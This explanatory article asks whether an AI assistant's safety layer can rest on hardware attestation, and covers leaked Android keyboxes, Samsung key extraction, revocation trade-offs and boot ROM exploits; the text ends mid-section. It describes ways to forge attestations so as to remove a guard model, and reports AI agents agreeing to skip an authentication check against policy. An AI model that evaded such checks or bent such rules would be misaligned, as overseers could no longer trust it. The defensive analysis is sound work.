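# Can a personal AI assistant's safety layer rely on one hardware root of trust? How device attestation fails

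## What device attestation is and what an assistant's safety layer asks of it

In device attestation, a phone, computer or server sends signed evidence about its hardware and software to someone who cannot inspect it. The device keeps a secret key in protected hardware and uses it to sign a statement about the software it runs. Another party checks the signature, compares the statement with what is expected of approved software, and decides what the device may do. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023 as RFC 9334, gives the example of a bank whose servers refuse to transact with a machine unless it is known to be in a good state.

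Attestation is harder for personal AI assistants. An assistant that reads mail and spends money needs limits, and the people who depend on those limits want proof that nobody has removed them. These limits form the assistant's safety layer, which consists of permission checks, input and output filters, a guard model (a second, smaller model that screens the main one), the fixed instructions that precede every conversation, and the safety training in the main model's weights. All of this is software or data, and much of it is stored on a device that someone can physically access. The obvious proposal is to base the safety layer on the device's hardware root of trust, the component whose correctness everything above it depends on, which is usually a secret key and the unchangeable code that runs first.

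### A phone assistant and a bank

An assistant on an ordinary Android phone might run its main model on the phone. The model has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 4 gigabytes if each takes four bits. A guard model reads every request and draft answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Ordinary program code checks permissions. The assistant may read the owner's mail and calendar and draft messages, and it may pay bills of up to €200 without asking. Requests too hard for the local model go to a larger model in a data centre.

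The owner's bank accepts payment orders from the assistant only if the approved model and the whole safety layer are in place. The bank cannot look inside the phone to check, so it has to decide based on the messages it receives over a network.

RFC 9334 names the parties involved in attestation. The phone is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier, here a server used by the bank, appraises that evidence, and the bank's payment system is the relying party, which acts on the result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the phone can produce trustworthy evidence. A reference value provider gives the verifier the measurements to expect. In the example, the phone maker can supply those measurements for the operating system, but only the assistant's maker can supply them for the model.

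### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the 4-gigabyte model file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so a short number can identify a large file. A measurement is a hash of code or data that the device records in a way that reveals any change. It doesn't show whether the code is any good. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the specifications for security chips, says that a software hash is meaningful to cloud customers only once it is tied to an audit or to published code.

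Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the message. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not who had access or whether the message is true. In attestation, the private key is called the attestation key, and its signatures can't be trusted if it ever leaves the protected hardware.

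The verifier still needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to a genuine phone, and certificates provide it. A certificate is a short document in which one party signs a statement about another party's public key. Certificates form chains in which the root key signs for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs for a phone's attestation key, and the attestation key signs the statement about the phone. No other party vouches for the root certificate, so the verifier must hold a copy in advance and trust it. According to Android's official developer guide, *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, phones that carry Google's apps and launched with Android 7.0 or later should have chains that end in a Google root certificate.

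### What the phone protects and what it records

Phones keep such keys in one of two places. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the main processor that the hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system, so that even malware with full control of Android cannot read what is inside. A secure element, which Android calls StrongBox, is a separate chip with its own processor and storage. Android's *Key and ID attestation*, the official description of the attestation format, rates both as highly resistant to remote compromise. It rates the secure element as highly resistant to direct attacks on the hardware, but the TEE as only moderately resistant.

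The protected hardware also needs an accurate record to sign, so the phone has to keep track of how it started. When the phone powers on, the processor runs the boot ROM, a small program fixed in the chip at the factory. The boot ROM starts the bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else.

Verified boot allows each stage of startup to run only approved code. A-SIT Plus' *Android Attestation Deep Dive* describes how the boot ROM checks the bootloader against key material that the manufacturer burned into the chip, the bootloader checks a signed block of metadata covering the system partitions, and the kernel keeps checking those partitions while the phone runs. A counter in tamper-resistant storage can also stop the phone from starting an older signed release whose flaws the manufacturer has since fixed, though not all devices advertise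 this protection. Many phones let the owner unlock the bootloader and install any system. Verified boot then no longer blocks unapproved code, and the phone's attestations report the bootloader as unlocked.

Measured boot refuses nothing. Each stage hashes the next one and adds the result to a running record before handing over control. Many PCs keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose registers ordinary software cannot set to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

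new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they ran, so one altered driver produces a different number, and later code has no practical way to restore the expected value. The verifier compares the final value with a reference value. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same process in general terms, in which the ROM measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel could go on to measure an application. Attesting an assistant's model would require at least that last step, which ordinary phone attestation leaves out.

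Android phones enforce with verified boot, then report the outcome and a digest of all the data that verified boot protects.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the assistant's app is registering with the bank so that it can send payment orders. On Android, an attestation is a statement about a newly made key, with a description of the phone attached. The app will later use this key to sign the orders.

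1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the challenge, and sends it to the phone. A recording of some earlier, successful attestation cannot contain this number.
2. The app asks the secure hardware for a new key pair. The secure hardware generates it and gathers what it knows about the phone, including the measurements and the boot result that the bootloader handed over when the phone started.
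3. The secure hardware writes all this, with the challenge, into a certificate for the new key and signs the certificate with the attestation key.
4. The app sends the chain of certificates to the verifier, which follows the signatures up to a root certificate that it already holds. Android warns developers never to do this check on the phone itself, since a compromised system could approve its own evidence. The guide also tells them to trust only the attestation data nearest the root, because an attacker can hang further certificates on the other end of the chain.
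5. The verifier looks up every certificate in the chain on a revocation list, which Google maintains, of keys that nobody should believe any longer. A leak is one reason for an entry, a software flaw another.
6. The verifier compares the contents with its reference values. The challenge must match exactly, the bootloader must be locked, the boot state must be "Verified", the security patches must be recent enough, and the app must have the right name and the right signer.
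7. The verifier reports its result and the bank accepts or refuses the new key. A-SIT Plus recommends logging a specific reason for each decision, such as a patch that is too old.

Access has to depend on the result of attestation, and this last step is easy to neglect. The Trusted Computing Group observes that attestations have no effect on security if a verifier merely files them where nobody reads them.

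The result can reach the bank in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the phone gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the bank, perhaps several times. In the background-check model, the phone sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work, but the result becomes less current the longer the phone keeps it.

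A fresh challenge shows that the device signed the statement after the verifier chose the number, but the facts in the statement may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues mention values that a device generates at boot and stores until it can reach a verifier. If a phone started cleanly three weeks ago and malware took it over yesterday without touching the protected partitions, the phone can still accurately report a clean start.

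### Three claims in one green tick

People who hear that a phone "passed attestation" may take any of three things from it.

- Claim A: the key sits in genuine hardware.
- Claim B: the boot chain and the operating system are unmodified.
- Claim C: the declared model and safety software produced this answer.

The bank in the example needs claim C. The seven steps above deliver A and, within limits, B.

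For A, if the chain ends in a Google root and none of its certificates has been revoked, the verifier knows that the key is "in hardware that Google believes to be secure" and has the properties that the certificate lists. If the chain ends anywhere else, Google makes no claim either way. For instance, phones that launched before Android 7.0 can produce certificates of the same form, signed with a key published in Android's source code. Because anyone can use that key, such a certificate proves nothing, though the phone itself may be secure.

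For B, the certificate contains a RootOfTrust structure, which reports one of four boot states. Green ("Verified") means the chain is unbroken from the manufacturer's root to the system partitions. Yellow means the chain is intact but starts from a key the user installed. Orange means the bootloader is unlocked, so no chain exists. Red means verification failed.

The other fields come in two lists. The TEE or the secure element enforces the first, and Android itself enforces the second. According to Android, a verifier can trust the second list only while the bootloader is locked and the boot state is Verified. The second list therefore depends on claim B and cannot serve as independent support for it.

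| Field in the attestation | What it holds | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| attestationSecurityLevel | Whether the new key lives in software, a TEE or a secure element | A |
| attestationChallenge | The verifier's random number | Freshness of the signature |
| verifiedBootState, deviceLocked | The boot state and whether the bootloader is locked | B |
| verifiedBootKey, verifiedBootHash | A hash of the key that approved the boot code; a digest of all data under verified boot | B |
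| osVersion and the three patch levels | Version of the operating system; age of its system, vendor and boot software | B |
| attestationApplicationId | Names, versions and signers of the apps that may use the key | Nearest to C, if B holds |

A newer version of the format, version 400, adds information about system modules that the phone has updated since its last full system update, according to the e Foundation's copy of Android's source code. This narrows a gap in claim B. But Android's test code, in the same copy, checks for the hash of these modules in the software-enforced list, so the hash is only as trustworthy as the operating system that reports it.

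No field in the attestation covers a model, a guard model, an instruction text or an answer. The closest is the application identifier, which Android describes as the platform's "belief" about which apps may use the key. It contains a hash of the developer's signing certificate, but it doesn't cover the app's contents, let alone a 4-gigabyte model that the app downloads after installation.

A phone maker could close part of the gap by shipping the model and the guard model on a partition that verified boot protects. The digest in verifiedBootHash would then cover both files, but every new model would require a system update. The bank would still learn only which files were on the phone when it started, not which of them computed the payment order or whether the app consulted the guard model at all. And when the assistant passes a hard request to the data centre, the phone's attestation does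 not cover the server that processes it.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the same gap in the signed logs that some AI agents keep of their actions. If the operator quietly swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the log can remain well formed and correctly signed, because the software whose integrity is in doubt wrote every line of it. Sokolov proposes recording a measurement of the model in a TPM register and including a hash of the agent's output, along with a fresh challenge, in the statement that the TPM signs.

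Sokolov tested this in four cases on a software emulation of a TPM. The verifier accepted a good state with a fresh challenge, flagged a changed model measurement, detected the replay of an old statement, and rejected a forged output that came with a genuine statement. This shows that the parts of the protocol work together. Sokolov acknowledges that it shows little about real devices, because the TPM was emulated and the "model" was a placeholder number, while a real deployment would have to hash gigabytes of weights. A verifier also can't check an output afterwards by running the model again, since a model that samples its words at random may give a different answer to the same question.

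Even if fully established, Claim C would show only which software ran. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) contrasts AI agents with services whose code is fixed and deterministic. Attesting the code of such a service in effect attests its behaviour, but an agent's actions emerge from reasoning that nobody can specify when the code is measured. The approved model, running with the approved guard model, might still pay a fraudulent invoice because an email was persuasive enough.

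### Two meanings of "single root"

The phrase "one hardware root of trust" can refer to two different things, and they fail differently.

One kind of root of trust is a component in the device. Birkholz and colleagues use "roots of trust" mostly for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. On the phone, these are the boot ROM and the hardware that protects the attestation key, and no lower layer measures either of them. A mistake in the boot ROM affects every phone with that chip, and no update can rewrite the ROM, whereas extracting a key that only one phone holds affects only that phone.

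The other is the root certificate, which RFC 9334 would call a trust anchor. The bank's verifier holds a handful of these and accepts any phone whose chain ends in one of them. Anyone who obtained a root's private key could forge attestations for phones that do not exist, which would cast doubt on the whole fleet. Conversely, a verifier that lacks the right root certificate can reject millions of sound phones. Attestation keys that a manufacturer installs in a whole batch of phones fall between the two in scope, since one leak casts doubt on every phone in the batch.

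A remedy for one of these failures does not fix the others. Adding a secure element to the phone does not help if the root certificate is compromised, nor does a second root certificate fix a flawed boot ROM. A bank with few customers could avoid relying on the fleet-wide root by storing each phone's own public key, as Birkholz and colleagues also describe. It would then trust only those phones instead of every phone from a manufacturer, but it would still depend on each phone's hardware.

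### Who might want to defeat the check

The phone's owner is a difficult case because attestation has to protect the bank against its own customer. Owners may want to switch off a guard model that irritates them, or run a different model and keep the privileges the bank grants, and they have unlimited physical access to the phone. Birkholz and colleagues accept that, for many devices, including mobile phones, the owner must not be able to extract the keys.

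A thief also has physical possession of the phone, but has less time before the owner reports the loss. The thief wants the payments that the assistant can make on its own. A reseller has the phone before the owner does, and can alter the assistant and put the phone back in its box. The same mechanism works in the owner's favour against both.

Malware arrives through the network or a malicious app, without physical access to the phone, and usually doesn't need to forge anything. If it takes control of the assistant's app while the phone still reports a green boot state, it can get its own payment orders signed with a key the bank has already accepted.

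The operator of the cloud service has physical access to the servers but not to the phone. It might run a cheaper model under the same name to save money, or leave out a filter because it slows down the answers. If the same company also supplies the reference values or runs the verifier, it is checking its own work.

The assistant itself may also be turned against the safety layer, because it runs on the phone with real permissions and a hostile instruction hidden in a web page or an email may misuse them. Kurtz and Krawiecka report an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two AI agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy, apparently because their language models treated the rule as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that attestation must be handled by deterministic code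 outside the language model. For the phone assistant, this means that the model may propose a payment, but ordinary code that the model cannot alter requests the attestation, and the bank's verifier checks it.

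## Android's leaked factory keys

The bank's check depends on only the phone's protected hardware being able to sign with the attestation key. On many Android phones, the manufacturer installed that key at the factory, and copies of some factory keys now circulate as files. Anyone who has a copy can sign false attestations for a phone whose real state would fail the check.

According to *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019), Google required manufacturers to install a "batch attestation key" that it provided on each phone with Android 8.0 or higher. All phones in a batch carry the same key.

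Sharing a key across phones protects privacy. If each phone signed with its own permanent key, any two services that received attestations could compare them and recognise the same phone. The Android 8 compatibility rules, in the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, therefore required manufacturers to share each key across enough phones to prevent this. One accepted way was to use a single key for a model variant until production passed 100,000 units, after which manufacturers could use a different key for each further 100,000.

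### How a key becomes a file

People who trade these keys use the name "keybox" for a text file that holds attestation keys and the certificate chain linking them to the root. Factories used keyboxes to load keys into phones. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that many manufacturers left the file on the phone encrypted, so that only that phone's secure hardware could decrypt it. A copy of such a file is useless on any other device.

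Android's reference code and manufacturers' test tools often have a second mode that imports unencrypted keys while engineers are getting a new device to work. If a manufacturer or one of its suppliers uses that mode on phones meant for sale, anyone who can read a phone's storage can copy its key. Google's certification rules forbid this, but according to A-SIT Plus, automated tests cannot check for it in general, so Google relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

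Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) gives another example of mishandling, in which a manufacturer publishes the keys that decrypt its firmware updates and one of the updates contains a keybox. Obtaining a keybox this way takes little effort. The other common route is a flaw in a phone's TEE, which takes specialist work to find. Such a flaw may let an attacker read out the attestation key, or make the TEE misreport how the phone started without extracting the key.

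Not every factory key is at risk, since many older phones used the encrypted form. A-SIT Plus therefore considers it too pessimistic to assume, as some people in the Android modification community do, that any phone's factory key can be leaked.

### What the holder of a key can sign

On an intact phone, even the operating system cannot use the attestation key to sign arbitrary messages. Android's interface does not allow it, as Birgisson (2023) pointed out in a discussion of the web's standard for passwordless login.

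Anyone with a copied factory key can write and sign a certificate with deviceLocked set to true, verifiedBootState set to Verified and a recent patch level. They can take the digest of the boot data from any genuine phone of the same model. A fresh challenge from the bank doesn't expose the forgery, because the forger signs after receiving it. The certificate chain still ends in Google's root, which has not been compromised.

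So claims A and B fail together. The bank may register a payment key stored in ordinary memory, on a phone that has an unlocked bootloader and whose owner has deleted the guard model. The phone doesn't have to belong to the batch that the leaked key came from.

How much leaked keys matter depends on who is attacking. A-SIT Plus argues that they suit large malware campaigns poorly, because the criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and the infrastructure to route requests through them, and phishing is cheaper. Owners who have modified their own phones benefit most from a leaked key, because it spares them from finding an exploit. A determined attacker with a specific victim can use a leaked key as one of several tools.

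A-SIT Plus concludes that leaked keys have "surprisingly little security impact" in most deployments, and that they mainly affect services that use attestation to decide whether a device is intact. The bank in the example is one such service.

### Samsung's key storage

A key can also be extracted after the phone has accurately attested to it. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022), in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, reverse-engineered the software that manages keys inside the TEE of Samsung's Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21 phones. They extracted keys that apps create and use, such as the payment key in the bank example, not the factory's attestation keys.

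A TEE has little storage, so it encrypts each app key and gives the encrypted key to Android to store. When the app needs the key, Android passes it back and the TEE decrypts it internally. Samsung used AES-GCM for this, a standard cipher that combines the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits. The stream depends on an encryption key and an initialisation vector, a number that must never repeat under the same encryption key. Samsung's design let the requesting software choose that number, and on some models the same software could also make the TEE derive the same encryption key again.

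With both repeated, two stored keys share one stream. If ⊕ stands for adding bit by bit without carrying, then:

stored₁ = key₁ ⊕ stream

stored₂ = key₂ ⊕ stream

key₂ = stored₁ ⊕ stored₂ ⊕ key₁

An attacker who controls Android can import a key₁ they already know. Everything else on the right-hand side of the last line is in Android's ordinary storage. Samsung's newer phones added randomness to the derivation, but they still accepted requests for the old format, which brought the weakness back.

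Shakevsky and colleagues estimated that about 100 million devices were affected. They also used the attack to bypass a passwordless web login that relied on a key in the phone's hardware. Samsung fixed the flaws in two updates in 2021, one that stopped callers from choosing the initialisation vector and one that removed the old format.

A verifier can now refuse phones whose patch level predates those updates, but it still can't check how a phone protects its stored keys. Android has since extended the attestation format several times, up to version 500, and no field describes how the TEE encrypts a key for storage. If another manufacturer made a similar mistake, the certificate would still look normal.

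### Google's revocation list

Revocation is the main defence once a factory key has leaked. Early attestation certificates each contained a web address where a verifier could look up revoked certificates. Barnes and Willden explain that Google found this too inflexible and replaced it in 2019 with one list at a fixed address.

Each entry on the list gives a certificate's serial number and its status, either "revoked" (permanent) or "suspended" (temporary). An entry can also include a reason, an expiry date and a short comment. The list includes only certificates with a problem, so a certificate's absence shows only that Google has not reported anything against it.

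Google's stated policy is that leaked keys always qualify for revocation. Android lists three ways leaks are discovered: Google notices something in the attestations that devices send, someone finds the key on social media or another public site, or a security researcher reports it. Revocation typically follows "within several days of discovery". Verifiers may accept a revoked key for a little longer, because they keep a copy of the revocation list for as long as Google's server permits instead of fetching it for every certificate.

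According to Android, Google usually delays revoking a key if it can securely supply the affected phones with new keys first. In deciding whether to delay, it also considers how many phones the revocation would affect. Because of the privacy rule, the legitimate phones in a batch sign with the same key as the forger, so a verifier that rejects the forger has to reject them all.

Revoking a key also does not by itself undo forgeries that a verifier has already accepted. Since the phone attests only when it registers a payment key, a forger who registered on Monday can keep paying after Google revokes the attestation key on Friday. To prevent this, the bank would have to store the serial numbers from every registration and periodically recheck them against the revocation list.

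### How long leaked keys stay useful

Companies that sell protection against leaked keys describe revocation as much slower than Google does. Licel says in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* that it sees maliciously used keyboxes "two months earlier on average", apparently meaning earlier than Google revokes them. Licel sells this information to a limited number of clients. It publishes no data behind the figure, and doesn't say how many keys it counted or how it decided that a use was malicious. Guardsquare, which sells app-protection software, also calls revocation slow and recommends that apps monitor for abuse themselves.

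A-SIT Plus gives a shorter period, citing community reports that keyboxes traded unencrypted often last "days to a couple of weeks" once their use becomes visible at scale. It warns readers to treat these reports as anecdotal. Many keyboxes on offer are scams because Google has already revoked them or soon will. Some sellers advertise "VIP" keyboxes that supposedly last months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises readers to doubt these claims. A-SIT Plus itself sells services to operators worried about leaked keys.

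These figures don't necessarily conflict. Google counts from the day it discovers a leak, while Licel seems to count from the first abuse it detects, which could come weeks earlier. Widely shared keys also have short lives because Google can find them too. People who want a key to last keep it private, and some now leave it on one device that answers requests for others. Two months is therefore a plausible lifetime for some keys, but there is no good evidence that it is the average.

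For the bank, the time from first abuse to revocation is what counts. Google's "several days" covers only the last part of it.

### An example: revoke or wait

Suppose a key shared by 100,000 phones leaks and forgers start using it. Except for the 100,000 figure, the numbers below are invented for illustration.

- Batch: 100,000 phones, all still in use.
- Exposure: 10% of the owners use a service that requires attestation and consults the revocation list. Revocation makes these 10,000 honest phones fail.
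- Cost of an honest failure: €15, once, for a call to the helpline and some other way of confirming the customer.
- Forgeries: services accept 50 forged attestations a day until Google revokes the key.
- Cost of a forgery: €200 on average, which is the most that the assistant may pay without asking.

Revoking the key costs 10,000 × €15 = €150,000. Waiting costs 50 × €200 = €10,000 a day.

| Days from first abuse to revocation | Forgeries accepted | Cost of the forgeries | Cost of revoking |
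|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| 14 | 700 | €140,000 | €150,000 |
| 60 | 3,000 | €600,000 | €150,000 |

The cost of the forgeries overtakes the cost of revocation on day 15. But if Google is going to revoke the key eventually, it should do so sooner, because revocation costs €150,000 whenever it happens and each day of waiting adds €10,000. Under these assumptions, waiting saves money only if it reduces the number of honest phones that fail.

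Supplying the phones with new keys does reduce the cost of revocation, by €15 for each exposed phone that gets one beforehand. A day's delay is therefore worth its cost if at least 667 exposed phones get new keys that day. At that rate, Google would finish the whole batch in about 15 days. If it can supply only 200 a day, or if these phones have no secure way to receive new keys, it should revoke at once. This is consistent with the first of Google's two reasons for delay. The second, the size of the batch, is weaker, because the batch will be just as large a month later unless enough owners have replaced their phones.

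The exposure figure is the least certain of the assumptions. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large survey of how Android apps store their keys, found 2,724 places in app code that request an attestation, equal to 0.98% of all the keys the apps create. An earlier scan, in January 2021, found that only five of 112,886 apps used key attestation. This suggests that a revocation would affect few apps. But *KeyDroid* counted keys in code rather than the people who use the apps, and one popular banking app can have millions of users. At an exposure of 1%, revocation would cost €15,000, and the cost of the forgeries would exceed that in a day and a half.

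The €200 figure is probably too high. If nine in ten forgeries come from owners who only want to use their own modified phones, the average loss might be €20, which would delay the break-even point to day 150. The bank may not accept that lower figure, because an owner who has removed the guard model has defeated the purpose of the check even if no money is missing.

The bank can make this decision itself instead of leaving it to Google, which has to weigh every service's interests at once. A-SIT Plus suggests that operators may keep their own revocation lists, and the bank could add a suspect key to its list the same afternoon. It could also keep accepting the key but trust it less, for instance by lowering the assistant's limit from €200 to €20 on phones that attest with it.

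To find suspect keys, Guardsquare recommends watching for one manufacturer's factory key on another manufacturer's phones, and for sudden spikes in the use of a single key. A modified phone can evade the first test by misreporting its make. A spike is harder to hide, but a patient forger with only a few accounts would not cause one.

### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's longer-term answer is to stop putting attestation keys into phones at the factory. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) announced the replacement, Remote Key Provisioning (RKP), under which the factory handles no secrets.

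The phone's secure hardware derives a key pair from a secret unique to that phone, and the private key never leaves the hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google, whose servers can then recognise requests from that phone. The phone gets its attestation keys when its owner first connects it to the internet.

1. The secure hardware generates several new key pairs, which will serve as attestation keys.
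2. Google's server sends a challenge.
3. The secure hardware signs a request that contains the challenge and the new public keys.
4. The server checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns a certificate chain for each new key.
5. Android stores the chains and assigns them to apps as they ask for attestations.

The certificates are generally valid for up to two months. The phone repeats the procedure when they expire or when it runs out of keys.

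This also deals with the privacy problem that led to shared keys. Each app gets a different attestation key, and the keys change regularly, so two services can't recognise a phone by comparing them. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* compatibility rules therefore now require manufacturers to prevent the keys from serving as permanent identifiers, instead of requiring them to share keys across many phones.

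Because each phone has its own attestation key, Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting any other. In the example above, revocation would affect only the attacker's phone instead of all 100,000, so Google would have no reason to delay it to protect honest customers. Even without a revocation, if Google refuses to issue a phone new certificates, the phone can no longer produce a valid attestation after about two months.

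Bires says that Google separates the server that recognises the phone from the attestation keys it certifies, so that Google cannot trace an attestation key back to the phone that requested it. If a researcher reports an abused certificate, Google can revoke it. But if the separation works as Bires describes, Google can't tell from the certificate alone which phone to refuse next time, so the same phone could request another one.

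The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, the design document for RKP, allows but discourages a second way for manufacturers to register their phones. The manufacturer uses its own certificate key to sign each public key, instead of uploading every one. Google first requires an audit of the factory's physical security, signing equipment and incident plans. The manufacturer must again guard a secret key, and anyone who stole it could enrol phones that do not exist.

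### The phones that RKP does not cover

RKP arrived more slowly than Google planned. Bires announced it as optional in Android 12 and required in Android 13, but Android's current guide describes it as still optional in Android 15. A-SIT Plus, however, says that Android 15 requires it. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only RKP, but an older phone updated to Android 16 can still have its factory key.

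These older phones will be around for years. They cannot replace their keys the way RKP phones do, and they still use Google's old root certificate, while RKP phones have moved to a new one. A bank that refused them all would shut out many honest customers. A-SIT Plus recommends that verifiers treat factory keys as more exposed and always check for revocation. It also recommends that services with higher requirements prefer or require RKP. The bank could therefore accept small payments from either kind of phone and larger ones only from RKP phones.

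The other remaining problem is broken secure hardware, which affects newer phones too. Guardsquare points out that someone who breaks into a phone's TEE could still read the short-lived keys it holds at the time. Android's guide says that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older mechanism, but this is true only of keys leaked from factories.

On phones that follow the first of the three phases in RKP's design document, the TEE holds the key pair that signs requests to Google. An attacker who extracted that key could keep requesting new certificates until Google noticed and cut the phone off. From the second phase on, only the boot ROM or an extension of it can reach the root key pair. Software that loads later uses keys derived from the same secret, so a flaw in the TEE no longer exposes the root key.

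Some attackers don't need any key. Guardsquare describes a published exploit for the boot software of certain phones with MediaTek chips. The exploit makes a modified phone report to its TEE that the bootloader is locked, and the TEE then signs this false statement with a genuine key. Several of the affected phones already use RKP.

Google can respond by refusing certificates to phones that run software with a known flaw, which Bires gives as one of the main reasons for the change. Honest owners of the same model also cannot pass attestation until they install a fixed version. This is still much better for them than permanent revocation of a factory key, if the manufacturer can fix the flaw with an update. An update cannot fix a flaw in the boot ROM.

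## Flaws in the first code a device runs

Software that loads later cannot detect a compromised boot ROM, because all its information about the startup comes from the ROM or from code that the ROM loaded. On a PC, for example, the TPM receives only the hashes that each stage sends it, not the code itself.

Suppose an attacker has replaced the PC's bootloader. A sound ROM sends the TPM the hash of the modified bootloader, the register ends up with an unexpected value, and the verifier rejects the PC. But if the attacker also controls the ROM while it runs, the ROM can load the modified bootloader and send the hash of the approved one, which anyone can compute from a published update. The modified bootloader can then load a modified kernel and send the approved kernel's hash. The register then holds the reference value, and the TPM uses a genuine key to sign that value together with the verifier's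 fresh challenge.

Hashing the ROM as well would not help. Its code is fixed in the chip at the factory, so attackers instead exploit a mistake in how it handles input or disturb the chip while it runs. Both attacks change only the contents of working memory, so a hash of the ROM's code would still be correct.

Android phones have the same weakness because the secure hardware signs whatever the bootloader reports. An attacker who controls the boot ROM could load a bootloader that falsely reports that the phone is locked, as in the MediaTek exploit that Guardsquare describes.

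### checkm8 and Apple's Secure Enclave

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in several generations of Apple chips. A CERT Coordination Center advisory by Hatleback, Dormann and Manion lists the A5 to A11 chips as vulnerable. These chips are in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X, and in some iPads, Apple Watches, iPod Touches and Apple TVs. The ROM could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which let an attacker run their own code on the processor.

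To use checkm8, an attacker needs physical access to the device and must connect it to a computer while it starts in Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, a low-level recovery mode. Schneier's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* quotes a summary of an interview with axi0mX, according to which an attacker cannot run checkm8 remotely and must repeat it every time the device boots. Apple could not fix the flaw with a software update because the ROM is read-only. Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical solution and said that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity.

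However, checkm8 did not give access to everything on the phone. Apple keeps the keys to the user's data in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor on the same chip with its own encrypted memory. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) explains that Apple designed the Enclave with another boot ROM exploit in mind. The Enclave slows down repeated passcode guesses and combines the passcode with its own key to protect the data. If someone switches the chip out of its normal production mode, the Enclave changes that key, and the existing data can no longer be decrypted.

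On the day checkm8 came out, Trail of Bits could not yet tell how much access it gave to the Enclave. Hatleback and colleagues later concluded that an attacker would need the owner's PIN or fingerprint to reach the information the Enclave protects.

This condition limits how much the Enclave would help the bank. Unlike a thief, the owner knows the PIN, and may want to remove the guard model. The Enclave can keep the owner's files secret from other people, but that doesn't show the bank that the main processor runs approved software.

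### Boot ROM flaws disclosed in 2026

In December 2025, the hardware wallet maker Ledger wrote that nobody had published an equivalent of checkm8 for newer chips. Within seven months, researchers had disclosed two more boot ROM flaws that attackers can exploit without disturbing the hardware, though both are in older chips.

The security firm Paradigm Shift published the usbliter8 exploit in June 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple's Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, it affects Apple's A12 and A13 chips, found in the iPhone XS, XR and 11, and the S4 and S5 chips in Apple Watches. It combines a bug in the USB controller with a weakness in how Apple configured the device's firmware. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the attacker needs a small microcontroller board and a phone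 in DFU mode, and that the exploit then takes less than two seconds.

Like checkm8, usbliter8 lets an attacker load unsigned boot software. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* reports that the research does not show a compromise of the Secure Enclave, although Paradigm Shift warns that controlling the boot ROM may open new ways to attack it. Apple told SecurityWeek that the exploit gives no direct access to users' files, photos or messages, and that it had fixed the flaw years earlier in newer designs, starting with the A14 and S6.

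Reports differ on whether the effects last. TechSpot says that altered firmware survives a reboot, while Security Affairs describes the switch out of production mode as temporary. Security Affairs' account is more plausible, because the ROM would check the altered firmware's signature again at the next ordinary start and reject it.

TechSpot also reports that Apple still updates the iPhone 11 and plans to support it for at least another year. A phone can therefore have the latest security patches and still have a boot ROM flaw that nobody can fix. A verifier that checks only the patch level would accept such a phone.

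The other flaw is in Qualcomm chips. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) lists seven affected chip series and rates the attack as highly complex. Kaspersky (2026) places the flaw in a protocol that the chips use in emergency recovery mode. An attacker with a few minutes of physical access could bypass the secure boot chain and, in some cases, install a backdoor that controls the whole device. Kaspersky reported the flaw to Qualcomm in March 2025, and Qualcomm acknowledged it a month later. Kaspersky warns that other Qualcomm chips may also be affected.

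The phone processors on Kaspersky's list are about a decade old and would struggle to run an 8-billion-parameter model, but the case shows how a reseller could use a boot ROM flaw. Kaspersky also warns that someone could compromise a device in the supply chain before its first owner receives it, or when it is sent for repair.

Researchers disclosed these flaws years after the chips came out. The A5 was released in 2011 and checkm8 in 2019. Apple released the A12 in 2018. The lack of a published exploit for a two-year-old chip is therefore weak evidence that its boot ROM is sound.

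### Ledger's attack on a recent MediaTek chip

Some attacks work even when the code has no mistakes. In fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs a processor so that it skips an instruction or carries it out wrongly. If the skipped instruction is part of a security check, the program continues as if the check had passed.

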